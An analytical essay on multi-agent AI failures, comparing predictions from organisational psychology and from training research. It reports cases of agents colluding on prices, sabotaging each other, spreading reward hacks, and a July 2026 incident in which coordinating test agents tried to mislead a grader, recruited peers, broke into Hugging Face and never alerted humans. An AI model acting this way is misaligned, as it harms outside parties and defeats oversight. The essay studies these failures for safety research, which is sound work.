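An agent may also follow its peers when nobody asks it to. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built BenchForm, a benchmark based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people heard others give the same wrong answer before answering themselves. The researchers tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Six other agents answered first, and the tested agent answered last.

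They measured conformity as

conformity rate = questions right alone but wrong in the group ÷ questions right alone

For the largest model in each of five families, the average conformity rate was 23.5% when the group gave a wrong answer. It rose to 31.3% when the group had answered correctly in earlier rounds before giving a wrong answer. In another version, the group was wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer. The agents then gave wrong answers to 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The researchers count this as conformity too, even though these agents were disagreeing with the group's current answer.

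Research on people correctly suggested that agents would sometimes abandon a right answer and agree with others, but social pressure is not the only possible reason. Six matching answers are evidence that the answer is correct, especially if the group has been right before, and distrusting a group with a poor record may also be sensible. A test could present the same answers as coming from six calculators with the same records of success. If the agent followed the calculators just as often, peer pressure would not be needed to explain its behaviour.

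Larger models were generally more independent. When the group gave wrong answers, the conformity rate was 95.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and 28.9% for the 72-billion-parameter one. All the models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

### When a manager can send work back

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared a prediction from organisational theory with one from research on language models. In the experiment, teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops. For each laptop, a hierarchical team and a flat team each wrote one report. The hierarchical team's manager could make another agent redo its work up to twice, while the flat team's manager could only comment. The two teams had the same roles, tools and models.

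The organisational theory predicted that a manager with authority would make the reports clearer by forcing the others to settle on a position. Research on language models predicted that the manager would make the reports less clear, because models tend to comply with criticism by adding cautious, vague text. Both predicted that flat teams would write more useful reports.

The flat teams' reports were clearer (d = 0.34, about a third of a standard deviation) and more useful (d = 0.42) than the hierarchical teams' reports, which used 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The hierarchical teams' first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports, which suggests that revision made them worse. Workers faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, so fear of punishment is a poor explanation of why the agents complied.

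Research on language models therefore gave the better prediction about clarity, and it also explained the extra hedging. The differences were small in practice, with average usefulness scores of 4.72 and 4.62 out of 5. The managers also differed in what they read, not only in their authority. In the hierarchical teams, the manager read all the work so far, while in the flat teams it read only the latest contribution. The experiment measured quality rather than misconduct, but Agachan and colleagues wrote down what each theory predicted for the same change, so the predictions can be compared.

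## Group failures among copies of one model

The benchmarks in the previous section measured how well agents fitted theories about people, so they cannot find a failure that no such theory describes. One place to look for such failures is among agents that are copies of each other. Companies don't employ copies of one person, so people who study companies have had little reason to study how such a workforce would behave. Supporters of borrowing from human research reply that people also make the same mistakes together, and that economists have studied this for decades. That research covers some failures among copies better than others.

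### Agreement without influence

In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started work at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

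An agent's output depends on its model and its context, so thirty agents with the same model and nearly the same context make each choice with nearly the same probabilities. If the model gives one branch name a probability of 60%, about 18 of the 30 agents will pick it, even if none of them has been told that the others exist.

Human conformity works differently, because it depends on hearing other people's answers first, as in Asch's experiments. Reid and colleagues likewise distinguish conformity, which arises when agents influence each other, from "monoculture", which comes from the system's design. In their invented example, five agents that check for fraud all run on versions of one model. Criminals find wording that the model misreads, so all five agents approve the payments, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. A common protection against conformity, collecting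 everyone's answer before showing anyone the others, would not help here.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues measured this similarity directly in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They gave 301 people and 16 models 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Everyone answered alone. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner's answer or differ from it. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

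| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The first row shows that copies agree far more than people do when neither has a reason to agree. The last row matters more for safety, because the copies were trying to differ and often failed. In their written reasoning, they usually recognised that they should pick something obscure, but two copies can pick the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. Models that reason at length before answering were better at differing, so this weakness may shrink.

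Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. But being able to communicate does not guarantee variety. Anthropic asked each agent in a group that could talk to one another to build something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

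### What ten copies are worth

Suppose ten agents check the same payment, and each misses a fraud 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If their errors are fully shared, the chance is 10%, the same as for one agent. Each agent is right 90% of the time in both cases, so testing the agents one at a time cannot show which case applies.

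Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured where some real models fall between these extremes. They ran copies of four small models separately on questions with two possible answers. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent agents:

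N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents, ρ is the correlation between them, and N_eff is the equivalent number of independent agents. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 in this case. In a simulated betting market, groups of 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than one copy.

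The correlation alone does not determine how often all ten agents fail together, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. If the agents share a single answer 68% of the time and answer independently otherwise, all ten miss the fraud about 6.8% of the time. That is much closer to one agent's error rate than to the one in ten billion expected from fully independent agents.

Begin and colleagues also found a cause in training when they compared versions of the same model from before and after developers trained it to favour answers people prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter one. Someone who started from training incentives could have predicted this, since rewarding every copy for the same kind of answer should make answers less varied. Research on employees gives no reason to expect it. However, the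 questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be in other work.

Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation in the market from 0.60 to 0.44. A manager might suggest this remedy, and it helped, but the ten agents were still equivalent to only about two independent ones. Mixing two different models did slightly better.

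Using models from several companies may not solve the problem either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Human forecasters would also show some correlation on this measure, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models often share mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company.

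The nearest subject in economics is herding, in which people copy those who chose before them because they assume those people know something. A researcher who knew about herding might well have predicted that many agents would make the same bad decision. But herding requires people to see each other's choices, so that researcher would probably have tried to hide the agents' choices from one another. The engineering of backup systems is more relevant here. Engineers in that field have long known that two pumps with the same design fault can fail together, and they would ask at once whether the ten agents shared a model.

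### A jammed job queue

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Research on people would have suggested this failure. Overuse of a shared resource is a standard problem in economics, and Hammond and colleagues include it in their taxonomy. Research on people would have been a poorer guide to the scale of the failure, because people in a queue get tired, go home or try again on a quieter day, and they do not all choose the same tactic at the same moment. Each agent's program was a reasonable way for one agent to get its job through, but it failed because all the agents had much the same idea.

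Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that making agents different from each other, an obvious remedy for these failures, can make them worse. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. When there was room for fewer than half, the agents did best when each decided at random, at a rate that matched the capacity. A mix of models overloaded the resource more often, and identical agents that learned from their results did worst because they moved as a herd. With more room, a mix of models that learned did best.

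Johnson's agents used tiny models that only predicted the next number in a series, so the result may not apply to agents that write their own programs. Still, devices on computer networks have long used a similar remedy, waiting a random time before trying again. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, although it warns that this depends on the model and its instructions. With random waiting, agents don't have to agree on anything, and the operator of the queue can enforce it.

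### Fixing prices with and without a private channel

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a market as competing sellers. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

In a close human comparison, Fonseca and Normann (2012, *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*) had students play sellers who chose prices from 0 to 100. The cheapest seller won all the customers, so full competition would push the price to 0 or 1. The table shows the average selling price.

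| Number of sellers | Without communication | With a chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

A researcher who knew the human results would have expected agents with a private channel to form cartels like those in Vending-Bench Arena, and four or more silent sellers to collude very little. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined many experiments with silent sellers and found that collusion declined from two sellers to three and from three to four.

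Anthropic's silent sellers seem to contradict this, but Anthropic does not report how high their prices were or how the results varied with the number of sellers. Identical prices alone do not show collusion, because sellers with the same costs would also reach the same price if they competed fiercely.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues report that sellers that ran DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and did not communicate charged 22% more than the competitive price when there were two of them, 36% more with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. They conclude that this pattern largely agrees with the standard theory of markets with few sellers, although three agents colluded more than two. By contrast, *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found that five firms run by GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level in a market where firms choose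 how much to produce.

Models did not have to be exact copies to collude. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, a larger and a smaller model still charged 21% too much. The increase was only 10% when only one seller took long-term profit into account, and 7% when one had less information about past prices. Having the same goal and information seems to have mattered more than being the same model.

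Research on human sellers was productive here, and it also suggests a threat that Anthropic's post does not cover. Fonseca and Normann let groups of four sellers chat at first, then closed the chat. The price afterwards averaged 67.0, compared with 6.0 in groups that had not yet communicated. Agents might also keep to an agreement they remember, so closing a private channel after discovering it could be too late. An experimenter could test this by closing the channel halfway through and comparing agents that keep their memories with agents that lose them.

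### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In an experiment described earlier, three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and they began to sabotage each other. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran the four-hour scenario 120 times for each model.

Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually did not. In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up. Agents that reached a truce often apologised in notes to each other, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

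Even a truce could leave users badly served. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest between the three versions. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and so gave up on what their users had asked for.

All the models quickly assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them, but each was following its own instructions. Psychologists call this the sinister attribution error. Roderick Kramer, who studies behaviour in organisations, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) that people often make "paranoid attributions for benign behaviors", for example over email. Organisational psychology could therefore have suggested this failure, including the distrust that follows.

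The explanation in *The sinister attribution error* is harder to apply to the agents. According to the paper, people tend to make this mistake when they are self-conscious or feel that others are evaluating them. The agents had a simpler reason for suspicion, because their work kept disappearing and nothing in their instructions explained why. Once the sabotage began, they were also right to think the others were working against them.

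Telling each agent at the start that the others have different instructions would help to separate these explanations. If the sabotage mostly stopped, mistaken suspicion was probably an important cause. If it continued, the incompatible goals were enough to cause it. A researcher could also tell some agents that somebody will evaluate their work, which should increase suspicion if the human explanation applies. Neither test would explain why Mythos 5 made peace so much more often than Opus 4.6, which would require knowing how the two models differ.

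### When group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a failure with a weaker human precedent. They used the naming game, which researchers also use with people to study how conventions form. Two agents from a group meet at random and each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Nobody asks the group to agree, but in most cases it eventually settles on one word.

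The researchers tested four models (QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) with 11 pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Every group consisted of copies of one model. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then sampled choices from those probabilities. Direct runs with the models gave similar results.

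Groups sometimes strengthened a preference their members already had, but they could also create a new one. GPT-4o had no clear initial preference between "White" and "African", yet groups of its copies tended to settle on "African", and larger groups did so more often.

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

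Interaction could even reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

Memory and chance explain the result. A test of a single agent measures its choice when its memory is empty. After a few meetings its memory contains both words, and the model may then favour one of them, perhaps not the one it preferred at first. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome before this bias has much effect, but in a large group the chance matches average out and the bias determines the outcome.

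Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the agents' memories push the share using one word up by two percentage points per round. If the group is evenly split, chance typically moves that share by about

0.5 ÷ √N

which is 16 points in a group of 10 but only 1.6 points in a group of 1,000. Chance hides the push in the small group and hardly affects it in the large one. In the actual simulations, the size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

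Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", but they mean only that a group's choice differs from its members' initial preferences. Settling on a word is harmless in itself, and groups that mix different models may behave differently. The finding matters mainly for testing, because a developer who tests one agent, or a team of ten, may learn little about how a thousand would behave together.

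Research on human conventions would have provided the game and part of the prediction. The standard mathematical model of the game assumes each player has a fixed preference, and correctly predicts that larger groups will strengthen that preference until the result is certain. It does not predict that a group will create or reverse a preference. A researcher who relied on it would have expected large groups of Llama agents to choose "straight" more reliably than a single agent, and would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

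## What the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face says for each view

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could attack software, and it intended each one to work alone. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and in July 2026 about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

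### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw, and no other, to obtain a secret string. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve this way.

On July 8 one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

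The next morning an agent with the same task but a much larger budget for reasoning found the board. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed rules for sharing work, such as naming an owner for each job and giving others a chance to veto a risky step. They did not always follow these rules well. For example, one agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead with the step.

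The group's main aim was to learn how the test was graded and to mislead the grader. Some of its experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. Some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent told it that the result would help hundreds of others and added "please honor commit". The volunteer appears to have gone ahead. But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own experiment shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

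The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, because agents hoped to find information about the grader there. On July 11 an agent showed that it could get data out of the company's systems. Among the 533 agents active on the board during this phase, the share taking part then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. New coordinators divided the work. Early on July 12 many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

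The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent obtained the string, and most agents already had it, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### Objections that changed little

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part. Another continued the attack but avoided shutting down the company's machines. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions further agents that left the board, and some that acted to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account gives the number of refusals, but the share of agents that joined shows they were rare.

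No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. This silence goes well beyond the bystander effect in people. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a one in 400 chance of reporting, the chance that none would do so was

(1 − 1/400)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Each agent's chance was therefore probably even lower, or the agents did not decide independently. In Darley and Latané's experiment, by contrast, a group of five was about as likely as a lone bystander to produce one helper. The agents that considered reporting wrote that it was not their task, or that they saw no way to reach anyone, which also differs from the reasons a bystander might give. None of the published examples shows an agent assuming that another had already reported the attack.

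One agent explained why it was carrying on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A psychologist would notice the mention of peers, while somebody who knew how the model was trained would pick out the agent's remark that the task was impossible.

### Peers, excuses and recruiters

Much of this behaviour fits research on people. Like the newcomers in Ashforth and Anand's theory, an agent that found the board on July 11 joined hundreds of others whose cheating was already routine, with established roles and rules. "Peers doing it" is close to the excuse that everyone does it. The recruiters also pressured agents in a familiar way, by reminding them of earlier promises.

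One agent's message could override another's objection. In OpenAI's account, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Unlike Milgram's volunteers, who had some reason to accept the experimenter's authority, this agent obeyed another agent that had no authority over it.

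The jump from 20% to over 90% is weaker evidence of peer influence than it looks. It followed the discovery of a method that worked, so agents gained a usable tool as well as an example to follow. Also, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and copies in the same position may make the same choice without influencing each other. Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 agents were therefore a selected minority of those OpenAI had started.

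Experiments published in November 2026 avoid some of these problems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes teams of coding agents that seldom cheated when working alone. It reports that once a cheat that the system had accepted appeared in a team's shared record, agents copied it in nearly every case, although their model and instructions had not changed. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason, but most also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. People, too, break rules more often after seeing signs that others have. However, the accepted cheat also gave the agents working code, so they may have copied it because it was useful, not because it made cheating seem normal.

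*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested differential association, a theory in criminology that people learn crime from those around them. In teams that mixed different models, 60.0% of agents cheated when a planted peer was silent, 65.0% when it was honest and 71.7% when it set a bad example. An honest peer did not reduce cheating in these teams. There were only 60 mixed teams, so chance could explain the increase with a bad example, but a bad example also increased cheating in the main run.

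The bad example made no difference to the three models that cheated most. Judging by the logs, a peer influenced a model mainly when the model was still deciding what to do. Most agents on the OpenAI board had probably started looking for cheats before they met any peers. If the experimental result applies to them, peer influence explains what they did next better than why they cheated at all.

### Impossible tasks and a habit of persisting

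The evidence about the tasks is stronger. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. An agent could stop once it had solved its task, but one with an impossible task and a large budget had days to look for other routes.

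Training may explain why so few gave up. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased as training went on. Training had rewarded some of these attempts. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not do this. It took control of its environment to change the time, and earned a reward.

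Sharing data with other agents through unapproved channels also increased sharply during training. OpenAI believes this behaviour spread from exercises that taught agents to delegate work to each other. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced it, so this explanation relies on OpenAI's analysis of its own records. The increase alone doesn't show which exercises caused it.

An experiment by Anthropic supports the general idea. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a Fortune report, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its tasks. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

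The article also describes an analysis of the July test by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two coauthors. An agent that could not solve its task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or the grader caught it cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and p is the chance that cheating succeeds. Cheating is then worth p on average and admitting failure is worth nothing, so cheating pays however small p is. If getting caught costs k, cheating is worth

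p − (1 − p)k

If p is 10%, a penalty above about 0.11 would make honesty the better choice. Test grades do not train a model, but these agents reasoned at length about how to pass, so the grading rule could still have influenced them.

A developer could also reward agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, which OpenAI now plans to do in training. But it is difficult to know which tasks are impossible, and if the grader cannot tell, agents could learn to give up on tasks that are merely hard.

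The agents' stated motives were mostly about passing the test. An AI model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and it could give an agent several labels.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access or credentials that the group could share | 66 |
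| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

If these labels are right, deference learned in subagent training was not the main stated reason for joining, since only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment. But Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully. The model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. There is stronger evidence for what the agents did than for why they did it, because the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their set of transcripts.

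A drive to pass does not explain why agents risked their own tasks for the group. Even an agent that had little to lose because it believed it had already failed would have gained nothing from helping. Training that rewards a team's result could teach agents to take such risks. Such training would also fit the finding that agents didn't seem to leave the work to others and then use the results.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than one per cent of its earlier level when the model had the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's coding product. That prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. The experiment changed the prompt and the software together, so their effects can't be separated, but it suggests that an operator can prevent much of this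 behaviour without retraining the model.

### Who expected what

It is easy to find a theory that fits an incident after reading about it, so in the table "expected" means that the behaviour follows from findings or warnings published before July 2026, even if nobody had applied them to this test.

| What happened | Research on people | Training and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with impossible tasks cheated | Expected, since people who miss targets overstate their results | Expected, since models have exploited flaws in grading for at least a decade |
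| Agents with separate tasks formed a group through a service meant for something else | No clear expectation | Expected in general terms, and traced to multi-agent training afterwards |
| Most active agents joined the attack | Expected, since people follow their peers | Explained afterwards by deference and a shared drive to pass |
| Agents risked their own tasks | Explained afterwards by loyalty and pressure | Explained afterwards by training for teamwork |
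| No agent alerted a human | Expected to be less likely in a group, but not to be absent | Expected, if the designers had noticed that agents had no obvious way to report |

Even the entries marked "expected" give organisational psychology too much credit, because some research on people supports the opposite prediction. Most of Milgram's volunteers stopped when two other teachers refused, so a psychologist could have predicted that a few open refusals would slow the attack. At least one agent said on the board that it would not take part, but most others carried on.

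Anderson cites two earlier warnings about groups of this kind. Hammond and colleagues warned that agents could combine or collude and develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single agent has. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* warned of rogue swarms that arise from misaligned objectives. Both warnings are based mainly on objectives, interaction and security rather than on employees' motives. Anderson cites no forecast from organisational psychology, but someone may have made one.

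As Anderson describes them, these warnings were broad, but a more specific one came from OpenAI's own training runs. On May 12 an agent left a note on the internal service asking others for a missing file, and in late May a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board. In early July the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. The repair happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed.

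This part of the story is a clear case of what Vaughan called structural secrecy, so organisational research fits it well. A researcher applying her work to OpenAI's staff could have asked who would hear about strange behaviour in a training run and who had the authority to stop the next test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on both.

### Reruns that would separate the readings

The attack is also a single case statistically. Agents on the same board affect each other, so 1,200 agents on one board are closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 independent observations. A rerun would need many separate boards.

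*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced only the first step of the attack, in which agents that cannot finish a task ask for help. One line in the agents' configuration that listed a shared message board was enough for them to start coordinating on it, although nobody had assigned it to them. This supports the view that a blocked task and an open channel can lead agents to form a group, but it doesn't show what makes the group attack another company.

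Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News, the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times and had made 27 of these cases public. These are claims in a lawsuit, but records of these cases would let researchers check whether impossible tasks or contact with other agents usually came first.

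A full experiment should use a closed simulation with an invented company as the target. The experimenter would randomly choose which agents see the board, so that its readers aren't only agents already looking for a way to cheat. Half the agents would have solvable tasks and half impossible ones. Some boards would have posts showing other agents already attacking the company. Others would give the same information in a document, with no sign that anyone had used it.

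If peer example is the main cause, agents with solvable tasks should also join the attack when they see others attacking, and few should join after reading only the document. If blocked tasks are the main cause, agents with impossible tasks should join in both versions, and agents with solvable tasks should mostly ignore the board. If both conditions are necessary, a developer could prevent the attack by removing either one.

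Testing the role of subagent training would require two versions of a model that differ only in that training. An agent without authority would post assignments to both. If the version with the training accepted many more of them, that would be controlled evidence for OpenAI's explanation, which currently has none. Only a developer can easily run this test.

The silence towards humans needs a separate test, in which only some agents have a visible way to report a problem. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* gives a reason to expect the two groups to differ. Of 420 agents in teams with a peer that set a bad example, 332 read its message, but the teams posted only 11 replies or other messages in all. Agents that expressed disapproval did so in their final report to the user.

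## How to measure which approach finds more real threats

A fair test of the two approaches requires predictions made before the results are known, so the Hugging Face attack cannot serve as one. None of the experiments described so far applied both approaches to the same system and counted the threats each one found. Agachan and colleagues' experiment with manager agents came closest, but it tested only one design change and measured the quality of reports rather than harm.

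Engineers face a similar choice between many methods of finding hazards. Their attempts to compare these methods show what to measure and what can go wrong.

### How other fields compare methods

STRIDE is Microsoft's technique for finding security threats. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through a system, then check each element for six kinds of threat, such as tampering and impersonation. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured how well 57 master's students used STRIDE on a digital newspaper system.

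In the first two years of the study, teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour, not counting time spent writing them up. About 19% of the threats they reported were wrong, and they missed 64% of the threats that applied to the system. In the third year, when the system included some security controls, teams found 0.5 correct threats per hour, 24% of their reported threats were wrong, and they missed 69% of the applicable threats.

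Results varied widely between teams around these averages. After the same training in the same technique, one team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. A comparison with one team per approach could therefore reflect differences between the teams rather than between the approaches.

Counting missed threats requires a complete list of threats. Scandariato and colleagues used STRIDE's own catalogue, so they could not count a threat outside it as missed. Multi-agent systems have no agreed catalogue, and borrowing one from either side of the dispute would favour that side.

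Counting threats also doesn't show how serious each one is. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE at two companies. People using either method found the same number of threats in a given time, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared three methods of working out what software must do to be safe. Fault tree analysis traces an accident back to its causes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component could fail. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies who or what controls each part of the system and examines what would happen if a command were missing, wrong or late. STPA can therefore find dangers that arise when every component works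 as designed.

Three groups of seven students each used every method once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance. This rotation kept a skilled group or an easy system from always helping the same method.

| Method | Share of all reported requirements that it found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
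| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA found about 36% more requirements than FMEA, but only about 10% more per minute. Each method's share of the total is also hard to interpret, because the total included every requirement that the three methods reported, correct or not. A method that produced many mistaken requirements would raise its own share and lower the others'.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* and found less difference between them. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. The researchers counted 13 as common to both, making 30 distinct hazards. One person carried out each analysis, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

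A second team may find threats that the first team missed even if both use the same method, so giving a new method only to the second team doesn't show that the method is better. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff of the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But this was a training programme with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the result was due to STPA. Similarly, if a psychologist finds a threat that a system's engineers missed, a second group of engineers might also have found something new.

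The closest precedent for testing predictions about behaviour also comes from nuclear power. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) had teams of analysts predict how operating crews would perform in simulated accidents, then compared the predictions with what real crews did. Several teams used each method, so the researchers could tell which errors came from the method and which from the analysts. An earlier international study mostly used one team per method, but it had another useful safeguard. According to the NRC, an independent group of experts compared the predictions with the crews' performance.

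### A theory for every result

Published matches between theories about people and the behaviour of agents probably make organisational psychology look more successful than it is, partly because there are so many theories to choose from. Suppose researchers tell agents that a colleague will review their work. If the agents then overlook more errors, the result fits diffusion of responsibility. If they overlook fewer, it fits research on accountability, which finds that people often think more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions.

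Psychologists can often say when each effect should occur. For example, an employee may take more care if the reviewer will know who made each mistake. But such a condition counts as a prediction only if the researcher states it before seeing the result.

Whether or not the small fines in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment reduced compliance, the result would have matched something known about people. Deterrence theory predicts that a fine will not reduce compliance, while the daycare study suggests that it might.

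If a researcher compares a result with k theories, and each has an even chance of getting the direction right by luck, the chance that at least one of them fits is

1 − 0.5ᵏ

With five independent theories, this is about 97%. A match therefore means little unless the researcher chose the theory in advance.

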